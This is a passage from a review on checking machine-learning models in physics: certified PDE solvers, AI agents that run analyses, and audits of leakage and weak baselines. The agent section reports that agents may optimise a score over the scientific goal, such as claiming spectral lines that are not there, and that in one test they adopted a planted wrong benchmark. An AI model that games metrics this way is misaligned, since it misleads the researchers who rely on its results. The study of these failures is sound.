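The proofs ran on a laptop, and each of the first three networks had taken less than half an hour to train. All four problems have one space dimension and one time dimension. Eiras and colleagues expect looser limits for larger networks and more complicated equations. The calculation is much easier with a single input. In a worked example, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) divides an interval into 10,000 pieces and proves that the residual never exceeds 0.077, compared with a typical size of 0.019 at the training points.

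A small residual does not always mean a small error. Suppose that the equation is $u' = u$ and that $u$ starts at zero, so the correct solution stays at zero. An approximation with a constant residual of 0.01 follows

$$u(t) = 0.01\,(e^{t} - 1)$$

and reaches 220 by $t = 10$. If the equation is $u' = -u$, the same residual never causes an error above 0.01. Eiras and colleagues found that residuals and errors tended to fall together for Burgers' equation, but they did not prove a limit on the error. Such a proof has to use the properties of the equation. Jun Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, supplies one for two kinds of equation from control theory, and *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) calculates error limits for several systems without knowing the true solution.

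One can also certify each answer instead of the whole network. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) does this for a heart treatment that uses electrical pulses. The solver must return a pattern of voltages and a pattern of currents. The true voltage pattern dissipates the least power of all those with the right values at the electrode and the ground. Any other overestimates how well the tissue conducts, which gives a lower limit on its resistance. The true current pattern also dissipates the least power of all those that carry a given current without creating or losing charge, so any other gives an upper limit. A small independent program calculates both limits and accounts for rounding.

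For networks that produced both voltage and current patterns, the limits were at most 0.0021% apart inside the training range. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% apart but still contained the true value. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true value in none of 14 tests outside the range. The check took 4% to 15% as long as a conventional solver. If a network returns only voltages, another program has to find the currents, which takes about as long as solving the original problem and cancels much of the network's speed advantage. For a different type of network, the limits were valid but too far apart to be useful.

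A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Dovelos's specification sets the conductivity of heart muscle at 0.25 siemens per metre and that of blood at 0.7, which gives a resistance of 93.95 ohms. If both conductivities were 10% higher in real tissue, the true resistance would be 85.4 ohms, but the certificate would still guarantee 93.95. Such a proof is a very strong form of verification, but validation requires measurements of real tissue.

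### AI agents that run whole analyses

Some physicists now let language models act as agents that choose data, write and run code, inspect the results and try again. Grosso and colleagues warn that such agents can reach plausible statistics through wrong physics, or optimise a measure that doesn't match the scientific goal. In the scheduling experiment, for example, a scheduler can score 100% on executability but make acceptable decisions only 5% of the time in the hardest scenarios. FORMA also has a score, separate from its credibility rating, that counts confirmed lines, and a wrong analysis can get the top score by claiming two lines that aren't there. An agent trained to raise that score could learn to report noise as lines.

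The review also points out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean catches an agent's mistakes, so the agent can try anything. Without such a tool, checking an agent's analysis can take as much work as writing it. As a partial safeguard, Grosso and colleagues want agents to follow the rules of a blinded analysis and tune their methods only on simulations.

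Dovelos's checker is a partial counterexample. Language models wrote three solvers for the heart problem. One was correct. Another never solved the equation, yet it passed a standard test in which engineers refine the grid and see whether the answer converges. The certificate did not support that program's answer. The checker also caught five bugs that Dovelos planted in the correct program, including one that changed the answer by only 0.2%. Mechanical checks can therefore show whether a physics program solved a stated equation, but validation is still needed to test whether the equation describes nature. Lean has the same limit, since it checks a proof of a stated theorem.

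White (2026), in *ASTRA*, tries to extend mechanical checks to the physical reasoning in an analysis. ASTRA is an automated system for astrophysics whose physics checks run every time, and no AI-generated interpretation can skip or override them. White tested it on 24 filaments of gas in star-forming clouds, where the question was whether gravity holds them together. A filament can support itself against gravity up to a critical mass per unit length,

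$$m_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{G}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of speeds in the gas and $G$ is the gravitational constant. ASTRA obtained this value by solving the equations for a cylinder of gas and found that the filaments have about half the critical mass.

White gave the same data and task to agents based on two leading language models from the same family. They fitted the curves about as well as ASTRA, but their conclusions about whether gravity binds the filaments split evenly across 12 runs. For six of the runs, White had added a note with a benchmark that was wrong by a factor of two. The agents used it in all six, although each report also stated the correct formula, and in one run the error reversed the conclusion. ASTRA calculated its own benchmark, flagged the discrepancy and kept the right answer.

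This is good evidence that a compulsory calculation can prevent a specific mistake. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because White designed the test, it covered one task, and ASTRA already contained the relevant equations. White distinguishes three increasingly demanding levels of check: confirming that units agree, comparing a result with published relations, and deriving a benchmark from basic equations. Only one of the six test cases, the filament analysis, reaches the third level. Checking units could not have caught the planted error, because neither the right benchmark nor the wrong one has units.

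White states that ASTRA guarantees only that the checks run, not that the physical conclusion is correct. Its calculation assumes a simple cylinder of gas at a single temperature. Magnetic fields could change the critical mass, and ASTRA would then repeat the same error in every run. By contrast, the agents' disagreement at least showed that something was wrong.

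## Audits of published studies

Automatic checks on single outputs are little help if the test that approved the model was faulty. Researchers who reread published studies in bulk, and sometimes rerun them, keep finding two faults. Either the test gives the model information it would not have in real use, or it compares the model with a weak competitor. Either fault can make a model seem to meet a specification when it does not.

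### Eight kinds of leakage

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, study the first fault, which is called *leakage*. It is a relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected or prepared the data, and that will be missing from the cases their claim is about. They distinguish eight kinds:

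- There is no test set, so researchers score the model on its own training data.
- Researchers prepare the training and test data together, for example when they fill in missing values.
- They use all the data, including the test data, to choose which inputs the model should have.
- Some examples appear in both sets.
- The model has an input that gives the answer away, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure.
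- A model meant to predict the future trains on data from after the test period.
- The two sets are not independent, for example because they contain different images of the same patient.
- The test set is unrepresentative. One study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Choosing a model's inputs before setting aside the test data can inflate its test accuracy. Suppose that researchers measure 10,000 genes in 50 patients, half of whom are ill, and that no gene has anything to do with the illness. The ten genes that best match the illness will still have a correlation with it of about 0.48 by chance. If the researchers pick these genes before dividing the patients into a training and a test group, the chance correlation will be present in both groups. A classifier that adds up the ten genes will be right for about 95% of the test patients but only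 50% of new ones. It would pass an acceptance criterion of 90%, even if the researchers had fixed that criterion in advance.

Duplicates have a simpler effect. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, and it has memorised a fraction $d$ of the test examples, its score is

$$d + (1-d)\,a$$

A model that is right 80% of the time on new examples scores 86% if 30% of the test set was in its training data and it gets all of those examples right. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, measured the effect of this leakage on models that detect software vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised their F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real vulnerabilities found.) The score rose almost in proportion to the share of the test set that leaked. The review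 reports leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. Leakage is hard to rule out in this field because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and often don't disclose their contents.

### 648 papers in 30 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan started from 22 earlier reviews, which had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by its last update in May 2024.

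Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together, these 20 covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. The share with problems ranged from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in a review of satellite imaging, which covered 17 papers. Across all 41 reviews, 648 papers had problems, and 156 of these came from one review of legal studies.

These figures can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science. Kapoor and Narayanan say the papers are not a coherent sample, and they call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The 55% could also be too high for science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field if they already suspect a problem. Medicine and biology dominate the list, which has no entry for astronomy or particle physics.

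Leakage means that a paper's evidence is weaker than it looked, or that its claim holds in fewer circumstances, but the conclusion may still be true. Kapoor and Narayanan don't regard leakage as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan has had several such failures in his own work.

### Predicting civil wars

To find out how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed studies that predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income and form of government. Political scientists had long made these predictions with logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Several newer papers reported that more complex models did much better.

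Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a systematic search and kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in the four papers that claimed an advantage for complex models and in none of the others. One of the four filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a data set filled in this way, and one used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

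Filling in missing values can leak information because the usual methods estimate each value from the rest of the table. If the table includes the test cases and their outcomes, an estimated income may partly reflect whether a war broke out. The leaked information was available to both simple and complex models, but complex models were better at using it.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Yu Wang, the complex model's advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. The logistic regression models did this well even though their designers had meant them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

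Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. One of them reported a score of 0.85 for its model on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% interval for that score ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that the model had no significant advantage over its competitors.

Finding the leaks in these four papers required the shared code, because nobody could have found them from the text alone. Some other errors are visible in the text. For example, if a test set has 40 ill and 60 healthy patients, and a model correctly identifies 90% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, its accuracy must be 93%. A paper that reports 96% contains a mistake. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 highly cited papers on medical images and found inconsistent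 scores in about 30% of them.

### Faster than what?

Scientists often build a surrogate because the original simulation is slow, so speed is part of the surrogate's specification. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined claims that neural networks solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They considered a comparison fair only if the methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard method was efficient for that problem.

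The first rule is needed because a standard solver can also run faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. Many solvers divide space into a grid and time into steps. In a typical two-dimensional case, making both ten times coarser makes the error 100 times larger and the calculation 1,000 times faster. If a network learns from a solver with an error of 0.01%, has an error of 1%, and runs 1,000 times faster, the same solver with the coarser grid and time steps would match it in both speed and accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that breaking this rule could lead someone to conclude that a method is much faster than itself.

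To find papers, they read the titles of everything published since 2016 by researchers they knew in the field, followed citations of two key papers, and added the co-authors of every relevant paper to their list of names. By April 2023 the list had 258 names, and they had picked out 358 papers for a closer look. Of these, 82 compared a network's speed with a standard method's, and 76 of those claimed that the network was faster.

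In 60 of the 76 papers (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so 79% may be too low. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger competitors, and the standard method won seven. Five of the ten show how far the results moved:

| Problem | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger method |
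|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (Fourier neural operator) | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (Google team) | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A substance carried along in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation and waves in one dimension | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

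*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) is a later, second audit of the Fourier neural operator, a popular type of network for such equations. It grades the original paper's claims one at a time, rating the evidence for accuracy on familiar problems as moderate and the evidence for speed as "Weak → Red Flag". The original paper's only measured comparison showed a speedup of about 440 times, not 1,000, and excluded about 12 hours of data generation and training. The evidence that the network generalises is also weak, because the test inputs came from the same random process as the training inputs.

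The 440 and the 7 are compatible, because the newer audit took the original paper's competitor as given and McGreivy and Hakim replaced it. The choice of competitor also determines when training pays off. If training takes a time $C$, and one problem takes the solver $s$ and the network $t$, the network saves time overall only after

$$N = \frac{C}{s-t}$$

problems. Suppose that the solver takes 2 seconds and the network is 440 times faster. With $C$ at 12 hours, the network breaks even after about 22,000 problems. Against a solver that is only 7 times slower than the network, it needs about 1.6 million.

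### Failures that nobody publishes

Only four of the 82 papers reported that the network did worse than the method it was compared with. McGreivy and Hakim suspect that many other failures went unpublished, or were published in a form that made them look like successes. Some papers gave running times for some equations but not others, and three compared the network with a weaker method in the abstract than in the results. In a random sample from the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned a positive or negative result; 220 of them mentioned only positive results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

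McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be much slower than standard methods for this kind of problem. Eighty per cent of the first group mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 8% of the second. These figures overstate the contrast because they had chosen the 76 papers for comparing speeds, so all of those papers were certain to mention speed somewhere. Only seven of the other 60 mentioned it anywhere, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, a share close to the first group's. It is more telling that 53 of the 60 papers never mentioned a known disadvantage. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

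Nick McGreivy also contributed to the problem by presenting a failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he recalls that as a doctoral student he tried a physics-informed network on a simple equation from plasma physics and could not get it to work reliably. A friend at another university had failed too.

Two researchers whose papers the audit criticised have responded publicly. Stephan Hoyer, a co-author of the Google paper in the table, called the audit "a nice summary of why I moved on" to weather and climate. His team had independently reached similar conclusions. Johannes Brandstetter, whose paper is in the fourth row, has co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), he accepts that fair comparison is a challenge and asks for stronger benchmark problems.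 He also argues that networks may do better on complicated industrial problems than on the simple ones in the audit.

Newer evidence partly supports him. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared networks with well-chosen solvers on underground water flow, fluid flow over time, and the air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. The comparison favours the networks because it leaves out the computation needed to train them. The networks could be much faster on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers did better on all three at high accuracy. A claim such as "100 times faster" therefore means little without a stated accuracy. The vehicle result also shows why the output should be specified. The network was fast partly because it predicted only the surface pressure, while the solver had to calculate the air flow around the whole vehicle.

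McGreivy and Hakim excluded underground flow and the type of simulation used for the vehicle, so their 79% figure does not apply to two of these three problems. They also excluded weather, climate and solid mechanics. Their audit covers nearly all of a small field up to early 2023, while the list of leaks covers scattered parts of many fields.

### A checklist and a plan

After a workshop on these failures, 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and health sciences wrote a checklist that any field could use (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023, *REFORMS*). They started from the steps of a typical study and three existing checklists, discussed a draft in an online meeting, and edited it together. They removed items that applied to only a few kinds of study, and each independently flagged unclear wording. They took no side where experts still disagree about methods.

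The list by Kapoor and colleagues has 32 items in eight sections, from study goals to the limits of the findings. Authors must state the population or distribution that their scientific claim is about and, in a later item, explain why the data represent it. In doing so, they state and defend an intended operating range. The items on study goals don't require a minimum score, so authors could complete that section without setting an acceptance criterion. The sixteen recommendations for scientific models leave more room for such a criterion, since they include having users help decide what is good enough. Kapoor and colleagues expect their list to be less useful for searches, such as those for new materials, where a laboratory can test each suggestion.

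*Science Advances* published the checklist in May 2024. Its creators hope that journals will require it, but Princeton's *REFORMS* page gives no figures on its use by journals or researchers, or on its effect on errors. The best evidence concerns a related form by Kapoor and Narayanan, with 21 questions about leakage. They applied it to the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. But they already knew where the leaks were, and they acknowledge that authors can fill in such a form incorrectly and give reviewers false confidence.

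A checklist completed at the end also can't show which decisions came before the results. Medical researchers and psychologists address this with *preregistration*, depositing a time-stamped plan before the analysis. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) adapts the idea to trained models. Before any training, researchers record their goals, the problem and how they will make it measurable. They may explore the data first, but not the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For a surrogate, such a plan could name the equations, the required accuracy and the competing solver, which would rule out most of the choices McGreivy and Hakim criticise.

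McGreivy and Hakim go further and want journals to offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers judge a study's plan and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Researchers would then have less reason to hide a failure. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend blind competitions, in which developers don't choose the test.

### How much astronomers specify beforehand

There seems to be no audit of how often astronomers or physicists state a model's purpose, operating range and acceptance criteria before testing it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Techniques for Observational Constraints* (2025) notes that systematic reviews of any kind are still rare in cosmology. *Results of the analysis of a survey for young scientists* (2026) covers the software and training of particle physicists, most of whom use machine learning or want to. They gave priority to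 practical sessions with experts and workshops on best practice, which suggests they want guidance but doesn't show what they write down about their models. The closest measurement comes from sociology, where Lundberg and colleagues found that none of the quantitative papers in a leading journal's 2018 issues gave a precise enough description of what the study aimed to estimate.

*Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers* (Marinho, 2026) tests networks trained to sort images into galaxies, nebulae and two kinds of star cluster. An audit of an earlier version had shown that the project needed a different design. The new data set has 1,110 image files but only 370 objects, each photographed in three colours, so Marinho kept all the images of an object in the same subset. Marinho fixed the division of the data, the rules for choosing settings, the controls and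 the final analysis before the test. Each model then made its predictions once, before a separate program opened the labels.

The best network averaged 87% across the four classes, compared with 25% for guessing. But one control, a simple decision tree that was given no images, scored 74% using only facts such as the width of the field of view and the object's catalogued size. Open star clusters are large, so their images typically cover a field about five times as wide as galaxy images do. In another control, Marinho blacked out the centre of each image, where the object is, and the networks still scored 73–80%.

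These controls show that a score of 87% is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise shapes, even when no object appears in both the training and test sets. They don't prove that the networks ignored the objects' shapes. Some of an object's light can extend beyond the blacked-out area, and its size is a real property that a classifier might reasonably use. Marinho also reports that the network designed for the project, which was expected to do well with few examples, scored 77%, the lowest of the three.
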